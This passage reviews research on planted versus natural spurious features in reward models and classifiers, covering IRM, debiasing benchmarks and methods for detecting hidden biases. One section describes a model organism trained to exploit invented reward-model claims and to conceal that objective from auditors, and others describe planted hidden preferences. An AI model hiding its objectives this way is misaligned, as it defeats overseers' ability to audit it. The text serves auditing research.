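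IRM's gain falls from 100 points on the invented data to 4.3 on SNLI, even though the shortcut is artificial in both. In the invented data, the extra letter predicted the noisy labels better than the real rule did (85% against 75%), so the ordinary model relied only on the letter. In SNLI, the sentences themselves allow about 90% accuracy and the marker only 80%, so the ordinary model had less reason to rely on the marker.

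The further fall from 4.3 points to 2.5 is harder to interpret. The clean control for the planted marker scored 88.9%, so IRM recovered 44% of the accuracy lost to the marker. The natural shortcut has no clean control, and the examples on which it fails are also harder in themselves, since human annotators disagree about them more often. IRM may therefore have removed a larger or a smaller share of the natural bias than of the planted one. Every pair also had the planted marker, while only 82% had telling wording and 52% had telling overlap. In separate experiments, IRM did worse when a smaller share of pairs had the shortcut. The 1.4-point gain on word overlap is well within the variation between IRM's training runs (standard deviation 3.9).

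The natural shortcuts exposed two problems that the planted ones hadn't. IRM reduced one half of the overlap bias, the tendency to reject implications whose sentences share few words, but slightly worsened the other half, the tendency to accept non-implications whose sentences share many. When the researchers cut the training data to control the strength of the natural biases, some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

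### Arbitrary words, length, gender and actors' names

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) ran IRM on a wider range of shortcuts. They trained only a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language model, so ordinary training and IRM had the same features available.

They built shortcuts into three datasets: book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, news articles in four categories, and film plots labelled thriller or romance. In one version, they inserted an arbitrary word, such as "moon" or "sun", before every word like "the" or "of", and the inserted word matched the label 70% or 90% of the time. In another, a hidden random variable changed some of the labels and also determined which word to insert, with an error rate of 1% or 10%. In the last version, they left the text unchanged and selected examples so that an existing feature matched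 the label in 70% or 90% of them. The feature was the star rating for book reviews and text length for news and film plots.

At test time, they reversed every shortcut. The table gives accuracy with ordinary training, then with IRM.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word, chosen by label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Inserted word, hidden cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
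| Selected rating or length | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM raised accuracy by an average of 51 points when the inserted word was chosen by label and by 25 points with selected ratings and lengths. Its final accuracy was about the same, at 73% and 75% respectively. The gains differ because the inserted words lowered the ordinary model's accuracy far more, so the larger gain does not show that IRM is better at removing them.

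Some of that damage came from the design. Before inserting the words that depended on the label, Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels, so that the real content wouldn't dominate. In a separate set of runs without flipped labels, the ordinary news classifier scored 80.7% with the shortcut reversed, better than IRM's 73.3% at the usual penalty weight. (Those runs also have ordinary training ahead of IRM in every test with a hidden cause, which contradicts the main results. The figures look more like accuracy on data where the shortcut still held.)

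The gender experiment used real biographies labelled by profession. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, and sampled training biographies so that 99% or 80% had the typical gender for their profession. Every test biography had the atypical gender. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ordinary training to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, than for dissimilar ones, such as rapper and nurse. When two professions are alike, their biographies contain fewer other clues, so a classifier is more likely to rely on gender. The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

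Gender was a natural feature, but the distribution was fairly artificial. The researchers chose the proportions and flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender a competitive predictor. In a single run with six professions, an ordinary classifier was right 70.6% of the time even when the correlation with gender was reversed, so IRM had much less to fix.

Actors' names were the hardest shortcut for IRM. In 5% of film reviews, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. They put Freeman in positive reviews and Sandler in negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The ordinary classifier got 75.9% of unedited reviews right, but only 57.4% when the name was paired with the opposite sentiment. With IRM at λ = 100, accuracy was 71.6% on unedited reviews and 67.1% with a misleading name. The average loss from a misleading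 name fell from 18.6 points to 4.9, but accuracy on unedited reviews also fell by about 4 points.

The average obscures IRM's failure to remove the effect of either name. Adding Freeman to negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, compared with 22.1 before. Adding Sandler to positive reviews, which had previously lowered accuracy, now raised it by 5.1 points. A weaker IRM penalty (λ = 75) removed the effect of Sandler's name almost exactly, but adding Freeman's still lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Grunenwald and colleagues suspect that DistilBERT already associated the two names with sentiment to different degrees, so one penalty weight couldn't suit both. That seems plausible, although the names were also much rarer than the arbitrary words, and their strength varied less between environments.

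### IRM on preference pairs

The problem with names is probably relevant to reward models, since they also start from pretrained language models. A test that plants only random strings could miss such uneven correction, because those strings have no prior associations.

IRM's large gains are less likely to carry over, because they depended on environments that the researchers built around a known shortcut. In preference data, different annotators or source datasets could serve as environments. IRM could then learn to ignore jokes, for example, because only some groups of annotators like them. But like the methods that rely on differences between annotators, it would keep a preference for length that every group shared equally.

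Reported results for IRM on natural environments are weak. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring differences. They also cite Dranker and colleagues as finding that IRM helped little when the genres of MNLI served as environments, but the published experiments don't include this comparison, because Dranker and colleagues built every environment around a known bias. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) applied a version of IRM to pretrained language models. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, this version worked better in controlled tests of bias removal than across broad, varied text.

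*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that rewards can be more reliable in some contexts than in others. Suppose careful annotators pick the more accurate answer 90% of the time and hurried ones 70% of the time. These rates match those of the planted phrase above, so IRM would penalise accuracy as it penalised the phrase. Distinguishing accuracy from the phrase would require an independent measure of how reliable each group's labels are.

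The penalty can also fail when a large model fits every training label almost perfectly. Scaling the model's scores then hardly changes the loss, so the penalty is close to zero whatever features the model uses. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by training only a linear layer. Developers usually train the whole reward model, though a single pass over the data makes such a close fit less likely.

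*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) introduces a related method, DIAL, and does test it on a reward model. DIAL learns from labelled preferences in one domain and unlabelled data from another. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods. In training, the other four were always of one kind, such as fruit, so "choose whatever isn't fruit" always worked. This rule failed on new foods, where the other four were vegetables. An ordinary reward model often did no better than chance on the new foods, while DIAL learned the intended rule. Like IRM's early successes, this result comes from a small artificial problem, here with 100 examples, and a natural bias may well vary less between domains.

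### Shortcuts that affect only part of the data

An experiment can also use realistic features but arrange them unrealistically. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* (first titled *Towards Real-world Debiasing*) that the standard image benchmarks do this. In Colored MNIST, for instance, each digit appears on its own background colour in nearly all training images.

The comparison uses two measures, magnitude and prevalence. Magnitude is the distance between the overall distribution of labels and the distribution among examples with a particular feature, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Prevalence is the share of examples that have any feature with a magnitude above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, prevalence is 1 in the benchmarks, 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, and 0.15 for race and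 predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset from the US criminal justice system. However, gender and heavy makeup in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, follow the benchmark pattern.

The same measure can be applied to preference pairs, where either answer has a 50% chance of being chosen without the feature. A planted feature with an 80/20 split has a magnitude of 0.22, one with a 70/30 split has a magnitude of 0.09, and the annotators' 65.5% preference for lists has a magnitude of 0.05. By this threshold, only the feature with the 80/20 split would count as a biased feature.

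Kuang and colleagues then rebuilt Colored MNIST with other patterns. In the benchmark pattern, each of the ten colours appears with its own digit 98% of the time. In the rare pattern, only one colour is tied to a digit this way. In the weak pattern, all ten colours are tied to digits, but each appears with its own digit only 50% of the time. They tested four methods that aren't told what the shortcut is. The table shows accuracy on images whose colour goes with a different digit.

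| Method | Benchmark pattern | Rare but strong | Common but weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.5% | 85.2% | 91.1% |
| LfF | 65.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| DisEnt | 68.3% | 66.5% | 73.9% |
| BE LfF | 66.9% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| BE DisEnt | 67.5% | 77.6% | 81.1% |

Every debiasing method outperforms ordinary training on the benchmark pattern but does worse on the other two, even on the images the method was designed to help with. On data with no shortcut, ordinary training scored 94.1% and LfF scored 70.2%.

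The cause is how these methods look for the shortcut. LfF (Learning from Failure) trains a deliberately biased model, assumes that examples difficult for that model contradict the shortcut, and gives them more weight when training a second model. This works when nearly every image contains the shortcut. When most don't, the biased model learns to recognise digits from the images without it. Those images become easy for the biased model, so they get little weight in the second model's training, even though they are the most useful for learning the task.

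To fix this, Kuang and colleagues cut each image into patches and shuffled them before training the biased model, so that it could learn colour but not shape. LfF then reached 90.6% on the rare pattern, higher than ordinary training. On a harder dataset, Corrupted CIFAR-10, all four methods with this change still scored lower than ordinary training on both realistic patterns.

A later paper, *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024), found a similar problem with a different method, which retrains a model on a small set of examples that seem to contradict the shortcut. On a version of CIFAR-10 with almost no shortcut, this lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 73.6%. Enlarging the set from 100 to 2,000 examples removed the drop, but choosing the best size would require knowing how strong the bias is.

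Such methods sometimes work on real data. Kuang and colleagues also tested JTT, which gives more weight to examples that an ordinary model gets wrong. It raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA and from 50.9% to 59.5% on a set of online comments, but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.0% on MNLI.

None of the main reward model debiasing methods works exactly like LfF, so the specific failure may not carry over. RRM comes closest, because it uses an ordinary reward model's errors to filter its added pairs. A planted test should still vary both how common the feature is and how strong it is.

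### From coloured squares to skin-lesion artifacts

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, studied how image classifiers acquire shortcuts. They put a small coloured square at the edge of every training image in nine simple tasks, such as telling mammals from dogs. The colour matched the label in 52% to 80% of images. They then put the squares on photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to recognise melanoma. To compare these with natural shortcuts, they used earlier results on artifacts that doctors leave in such photographs, including rulers, ink markings, hair and gel bubbles.

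In all three settings, performance on test images with a misleading square fell steadily as the shortcut got stronger in training. Even correlations of 52% to 60% had an effect, although at 52% the best use of the colour shifts the log-odds by only 0.08. When the square was missing or had a new colour, performance hardly depended on the training bias in any of the settings. In the simple tasks, the slope of performance against training bias was about nine times steeper with misleading squares than with no squares. The classifiers had also learned the real features, and used the shortcut only when it was present.

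This is fairly good evidence that planted and natural shortcuts can behave alike while a model is learning them, but much weaker evidence that they respond alike to attempts to remove them. Bissoto and colleagues report that the findings held with group DRO, a debiasing method that uses labels for the shortcut, but they didn't compare remedies across the three settings. The artifact experiment is also less controlled, because nobody could photograph the same lesion again without the ruler. The earlier study instead strengthened the correlation by moving photographs between the training and test sets, so the lesions themselves changed with the level of bias.

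Reward models may be less sensitive to such weak correlations, because they are usually trained on each pair only once. But every image here had a square, which corresponds to full coverage. A preference dataset in which the longer answer wins 55% of the time also has nearly full coverage, because two answers rarely have exactly the same length.

### The case for simple artificial tests

Artificial data aren't necessarily a poor guide to which method is best. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 methods and found that their rankings often differ between benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds, whose images show birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

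They explain this by how much difficulty the shortcut adds. That depends on how strongly the shortcut predicts the label, how easily the model can detect it and how hard the real task is. To measure it, they train an ordinary model and one that gives extra weight to small groups of examples, then compare how well each predicts the worst-performing group. The resulting number is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. A valid benchmark should agree most with others that have similar numbers, and by this standard the artificial Waterbirds did better than natural datasets such as CelebA. (It may have had help from a near-copy with city backgrounds, which the researchers added to the comparison.)

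Bell and colleagues advise developers to choose the benchmark whose number is closest to that of their own data. For reward models, developers could similarly choose among planted features of different strengths. They would need a label for the natural bias, so this would help with length but not with a bias nobody has found.

Simple tests can also expose faults. In *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) borrowed an idea from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small part of a program in isolation. They used a regression problem with invented numbers, in which some features cause the outcome and the outcome causes others. In the original version, every true weight was one, which is also the value at which IRMv1 fixes its scaling factor. Xiao and Madhyastha drew the weights at random instead. IRM beat ordinary training in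 all four versions of the problem when the weights were roughly the original size, but lost in all four when they were much smaller.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also finds that the practical version of IRM can fail on very simple problems. In these problems, the environments differ and the true relationship stays the same, which is what IRM is supposed to need, so the failure must come from the method or its optimisation. On a real dataset, the failure would be hard to diagnose because it might also come from noisy data or badly chosen environments.

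The argument works only if the test meets the method's assumptions. IRM would keep a phrase planted at 80% in every environment, and that wouldn't be a fault. A fair unit test of IRM on a reward model would plant the phrase at 70% in one environment and 90% in the other, then add it to new answers and check that their scores stay the same. If the scores change, there is little reason to spend money testing the method against length or flattery.

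## Whether planted features are easier to detect

In informed tests, the feature is already known, but a developer whose reward model has an unknown bias has to find it first. A fixed planted phrase is very easy to find in preference data. Finding a planted feature in a trained model can be easy or very hard, depending on the feature, how the model was trained and how people search. Most of the evidence comes from language models and text classifiers, because few researchers have tried this with reward models.

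### Counting phrases in the data

In 10,000 preference pairs with 40% coverage and a 70% direction rate, a planted phrase appears in 2,800 chosen answers and 1,200 rejected ones. If the phrase were unrelated to the labels, each count would be about 2,000, with a standard deviation of 32. The count for chosen answers is 25 standard deviations higher than this. Someone who didn't know the phrase could run the same test on every short string in the dataset. Among a million strings, chance alone would produce gaps of about five standard deviations, so the phrase would still be obvious. At the same direction rate, coverage of just over 2% would produce a gap of six standard deviations.

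The test detects any feature that predicts the label, spurious or not. Annotators prefer lists 65.5% of the time, so 4,000 pairs with a list in only one answer would produce a gap of almost 20 standard deviations, and lists would easily pass. Longer answers contain more of nearly every word, so if annotators prefer long answers, many ordinary words will pass too. The planted phrase is easy to pick out among these features because it is always the same string and a reader can see that it adds nothing.

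The test can fail when the flattery is paraphrased. Suppose a language model writes new flattery for each of the same 4,000 answers, so that no sentence recurs often. The word "great" might appear in a tenth of the flattering passages, which puts it in 280 chosen answers and 120 rejected ones. If another 1,000 chosen and 1,000 rejected answers already contained the word, and no pair has it in both answers, the totals are 1,280 and 1,120. The gap is only 3.3 standard deviations, and about 25 of 50,000 different words would show a gap this large, in standard deviations, by chance. A classifier that combined many words could detect the flattery, but someone would still have to work out what the words with small weights had in common.

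A feature can be equally common in chosen and rejected answers overall if the answer it marks depends on the prompt. For example, if bold text marks the chosen answer in mathematics and the rejected one in coding, no one would notice the pattern without splitting the data by topic.

### Asking which words a model relied on

Another approach is to examine the trained model with an attribution method, which scores each word in a text by how much it contributed to the model's output. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted words in text classification data to test whether such methods can find a shortcut.

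The experiments used film reviews and Wikipedia comments, plus 20% more examples containing made-up words that determined the label. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In another, that word determined the label only if a second special word was also present. In the version hardest for a frequency test to detect, every added example contained both words and their order determined the label, so neither word predicted the label by itself.

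Before testing the attribution methods, the researchers checked that the models had learned the shortcut. Models trained with the planted examples scored close to 100% on new texts labelled by the shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The researchers then counted how many of the top-ranked words were planted, checking only the top word for the simplest shortcut and the top two for the others. The table shows their results averaged over three datasets, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network.

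| Attribution method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 99% | 95% | 99% | 77% | 51% | 53% |
| Gradient times input | 43% | 45% | 43% | 100% | 60% | 87% |
| LIME | 99% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 78% | 77% |

The size of the gradient measures how strongly the output would react to a small change in a word's internal representation. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by that representation. LIME hides random words and fits a simple model to the effects. Gradient size worked almost perfectly on BERT but badly on the LSTM, and gradient times input did the reverse. Averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring its overall size cut the success rate on BERT to around 40%.

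A fixed phrase planted in a reward model should therefore be easy to find with the right attribution method, but nobody could tell in advance which method is right for a given model. A test with a planted word can identify it, but is much less informative about biases that aren't tied to particular words. Bastings and colleagues chose word-based shortcuts partly because attribution methods highlight words, and they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts. Sycophancy would presumably be harder still, since the highlights might fall on an ordinary sentence that agrees with the user.

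### A planted bonus in a reward model's scores

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested detection directly on a reward model. They added a bonus to its scores whenever an answer opened with a word like "Sure" or contained section headings or a list, and added random noise to stand in for everything else that affects a score. They then showed sampled answers and scores to a language model and recorded whether it proposed the right feature.

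The language model often proposed the planted feature, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Some of these successes may have been guesses, because a language model might propose a familiar feature such as lists whatever the scores were. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy conclude that some of the features it proposed did not separate high scores from low ones. Running the same test with no bonus would show how many of the successes were guesses.

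Detection depended heavily on how often the feature appeared in the sampled answers. The language model did best when many answers had the feature and many lacked it. The estimates are rough because each setting had only ten runs, but the effect makes sense, since the model can't detect a pattern that is missing from its sample. A rare feature can still matter to users, because best-of-N selection can make it common.

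This experiment added a bonus to the reward model's scores without changing the model. It tests whether someone can detect the bonus from the scores, which is the same problem for planted and natural biases. It can't test methods that examine the model's internals.

### The auditing game

The best-known search for planted features was an "auditing game" that Marks and colleagues organised in 2025. Four human teams investigated a language model, rather than a reward model, that had a hidden objective. Its makers had invented 52 claims about how reward models score responses, such as that recipes score higher when they include chocolate. They had trained the model to treat these claims as true and to act on them without disclosing that it did so.

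In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model organism from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing the 52 claims. Next they sampled answers, scored each by how many of the relevant claims it exploited, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the high-scoring answers. Finally, they had Claude try to extract confessions and trained the model to conceal its objective in those conversations.

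The model also exploited five claims that were left out of the DPO stage, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Before the concealment training, an automated questioner could get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards, the model almost never revealed it, even when the questioner already knew what it was. In the original game, Marks and colleagues had got revealing text from 1.2% of samples by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, and from 11.4% by having it describe the assistant in the third person. Both techniques also stopped working after the concealment training.

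Planted features aren't always easy to find. In the original game, not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. But much of the difficulty came from the concealment training, which has no counterpart in a reward model. A reward model only returns a score, so nobody can ask it about its biases, but it also can't give misleading answers about them. Anyone who suspects a bias toward chocolate can add chocolate to a recipe and see whether the score rises. The planted habits were also narrow, and that difficulty does carry over to reward models. A preference for chocolate shows up only in recipes, so a team that never asked for a recipe would miss it.

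### Comparing a model with the one it came from

Comparing the model before and after training can narrow the search. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran the rebuilt model and the original Llama on ordinary web text. At each position, they compared the scores the two models gave to every possible next token and listed the tokens whose scores had risen most. They then ranked tokens by how often they were listed. The recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts and the 100 largest increases at each position.

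The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (one claim is about that programming language) and several chemical element names (another is about atomic numbers). Kocher and colleagues could connect tokens to at least a third of the 52 claims, although the web text was unrelated to the claims and the model had learned to hide its objective. Colour words also appeared for Spanish and multilingual texts, which matches a claim about answers in Spanish.

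"At least a third" is generous because Kocher and colleagues had the list of claims and looked for matches. Someone without the list would have little idea what to make of "math" and "population", and some matches to such broad words could be coincidences. The tokens could save an auditor many hours by narrowing the search, but the auditor would still have to work out the claim and test it.

Detecting planted features may work partly because many models that contain them are unusually easy to interpret. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models that researchers had trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. They averaged the change that this training made to a model's internal activity over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then translated the result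 into words. For the cake model, the words included "Culinary". Adding the same change to the model's activity while it was writing made it produce text like its training documents.

They gave these results to an AI agent, which could also ask each model five questions. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no internal results identified it for 39%.

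Their explanation is that every training document was about cakes, so the model could lower its loss by representing cakes constantly. Removing this change from the model's activations made it worse at predicting its training documents but, for two of the three models they examined, better at predicting ordinary text.

If that is right, varied training data should weaken the traces, and it did. Adding one ordinary document for every ten planted ones reduced them substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agent could on average identify no more than the general subject. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain some of the reduction. Minder and colleagues also found few or no traces after broad chat training, and they warn that narrowly trained models are poor substitutes for models that acquired a behaviour in the ordinary way.

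Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution experiment with their method, Diff Mining, using up to two ordinary documents for each planted one. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the earlier method at every ratio. Dilution had evidently hidden the planted subject from the earlier method without removing it.

Planted preference data are usually diluted from the start. In the bold-text experiment, for instance, the planted pairs made up less than 1% of the training data, and the rest covered all kinds of subjects. A reward model trained this way probably resembles the diluted models more than the pure cake model. Detecting a bias by comparing models also requires one without the bias. The clean control is ideal for a planted feature, but there may be no such model for a natural bias. If a reward model's preference for length came from the language model it started from, as seems likely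 in the DIR study, comparing those two models could miss the preference.

### When the search resembles the plant

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) also compare a suspect language model with its original, but they use the difference to amplify the bias. They gave a language model a hidden preference for owls or Fanta, and picked a version that showed it only when asked about animals or drinks. To expose the preference, they added a small set of trainable values to the original model and trained them to imitate the suspect one. The set was too small to copy every difference between the models, so it captured mainly the most consistent one, which was the bias.

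An automated auditor that didn't know the subject found the owl preference in 37% of sessions with the suspect model and in 70% with the amplified copy. For Fanta, the rate rose from 33% to 100%. Imitating the suspect with a larger attachment of a different type, or with a full copy of the model, worked much less well, and for owls it made detection less likely than with the suspect itself.

The successful attachment resembles the plant, which may partly explain this. Talaei and colleagues created the bias by training a model to behave as if it had read a hidden instruction, and their attachment works like extra text in front of the prompt. They cite this similarity as a reason for the attachment's advantage. They also report amplification with another model family and after further training, so the method doesn't depend on a single setup. But a natural bias might not have this form, and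 the 100% for Fanta may be higher than we should expect elsewhere.

### The same planting method with different results

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, show how much recovery can vary when they plant every feature in roughly the same way. (A model organism is a model that researchers give an unwanted behaviour so they can study it.) They trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients or give Asian patients low doses. Each bias had 1,500 training examples with the relevant patient group and 500 without it. This produced 163 models that reliably showed their bias.

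An AI auditor was told only that the model might be biased. It saw ten of the model's answers and could then question the model for up to 15 turns. A judge scored how closely the auditor's conclusion matched the truth on a scale from 1 to 5. The race bias was the easiest to identify and the age bias was the hardest.

The likely reason is that some of the models' explanations revealed the bias. When a model picked the biased answer and explained its reasoning, the explanation mentioned the patient's race 79% of the time, sex 44% of the time and age only 9% of the time. Models whose explanations mentioned the attribute more often were also much easier to audit (the correlation was 0.79). The researchers didn't plant this difference on purpose, since they trained the models only on which option to choose. The auditor used an average of just 3.4 turns when it had no internal tools, so one that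 used more turns might have done better on age.

Tools for looking inside the model helped with the race bias but not reliably with the others. One tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words that the model's internal activity is pushing towards. For one model it listed "Asians", "ethnicity" and "minimal", and the auditor's score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. Another tool changes the model's internal activity to steer it towards honesty. On the age bias, steering lowered the average score by 0.21. In the worst case, the steered model mentioned lithium, a drug that wasn't in the question. The auditor spent one whole investigation on a theory about bipolar disorder and didn't test the patient's age in any investigation. Its score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

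The training method also affects how easily a planted feature is detected. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) had already found this with three harmless quirks, each installed in up to seven ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of those models and found that a simple tool for reading internal activity worked better on the ones that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In the medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more about those with the race bias if they had stayed accurate on medical questions, but less about those with the gender bias if they had stayed good at conversation.

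They also disagree with Minder and colleagues about how to make planted models realistic. In all six comparisons, mixing in chat data made a model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original's. Their models left almost no readable traces even without the chat data, so there was little for it to remove. They recommend training with DPO and then moving the weights partway back towards the original model.

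The age result is probably the most relevant to reward models. A standard reward model writes no reasoning, so an auditor loses the clue that best predicted success in this study, a mention of the patient's race in the model's explanation.

### Searching for natural biases

*RewardExplainer* looks in three released reward models for biases that nobody planted. It trains a language model, the explainer, to read a prompt and two answers and describe what the reward model rewards in the higher-scoring answer.

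The explainer's training has two stages. It first learns to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. In the second stage, it proposes several features for each pair of answers, and another language model tests each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer features that passed over features that didn't.

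On new pairs, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer, while 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's did. A quarter would pass if each edit moved the score up or down at random, so the trained explainer finds real preferences, but most of its proposals failed.

The search for biases needs judgement because a preference isn't necessarily a bias. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six suspected biases, which GPT-5.5 helped to sort: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, adding related topics, assertive phrasing and precise statements of uncertainty. The last one is debatable, because an honest error range makes an answer better.

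The search also wasn't completely blind, because the explainer's training data included two collections built around known reward model weaknesses. One was the edited pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, which cover length and jargon. Padding and polished technical wording closely resemble those features.

The researchers then retrained the reward models on rejected answers with a suspected bias added. As a control, they retrained the models on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Each cell gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, then on JudgeBiasBench. Both benchmarks test resistance to superficial features.

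| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2%, 62.6% | 74.8%, 65.1% | 77.8%, 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2%, 69.0% | 76.2%, 70.1% | 78.7%, 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9%, 75.8% | 77.6%, 76.4% | 78.0%, 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. The targeted data made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench for the first two models, which suggests that the explainer had found real biases. Skywork hardly changed on either test. It may have had fewer of these biases, or its remaining ones may be kinds the search missed.

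### What counts as finding everything

Recall is the share of existing biases that a search finds. It is easy to compute for planted features because the experimenters have the full list. Diff Mining, for example, found at least a third of the 52 claims there were to find in the auditing model. *RewardExplainer* found six suspected biases in RM-Mistral-7B, but the total number in that model is unknown. Recall would be 60% if there are ten and 3% if there are 200.

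For natural biases, researchers can measure only precision, the share of proposed features that are confirmed. Precision was 10 out of 17 in the search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy. A cautious search can have high precision and still miss nearly all the biases, so we can't conclude from the existing numbers that planted features are easier to find than natural ones, though this is plausible for a fixed phrase. The studies also differ in what they count as detecting a feature. Bastings and colleagues required the exact word, Kocher and colleagues accepted a related one, and *RewardExplainer* required the score to move in the right direction after two edits.

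Well-known natural biases, such as length, provide a list for testing a search, but they are probably easier to find than average because somebody has already found them. The language models that propose candidates were also trained on text about these biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy didn't tell their model that it was looking for reward model biases, so that it wouldn't repeat the known ones.

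Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their solution would partly work here. Suppose one search finds 20 biases in a reward model, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second search found a quarter of the biases on the first list. If the searches are independent, it presumably found a quarter of all the biases, which puts the total at 60. But two searches that both rely on language models to propose candidates aren't independent. They will tend to find the same obvious biases and miss the same strange ones, so the estimated total will be too low and the estimated recall too high.
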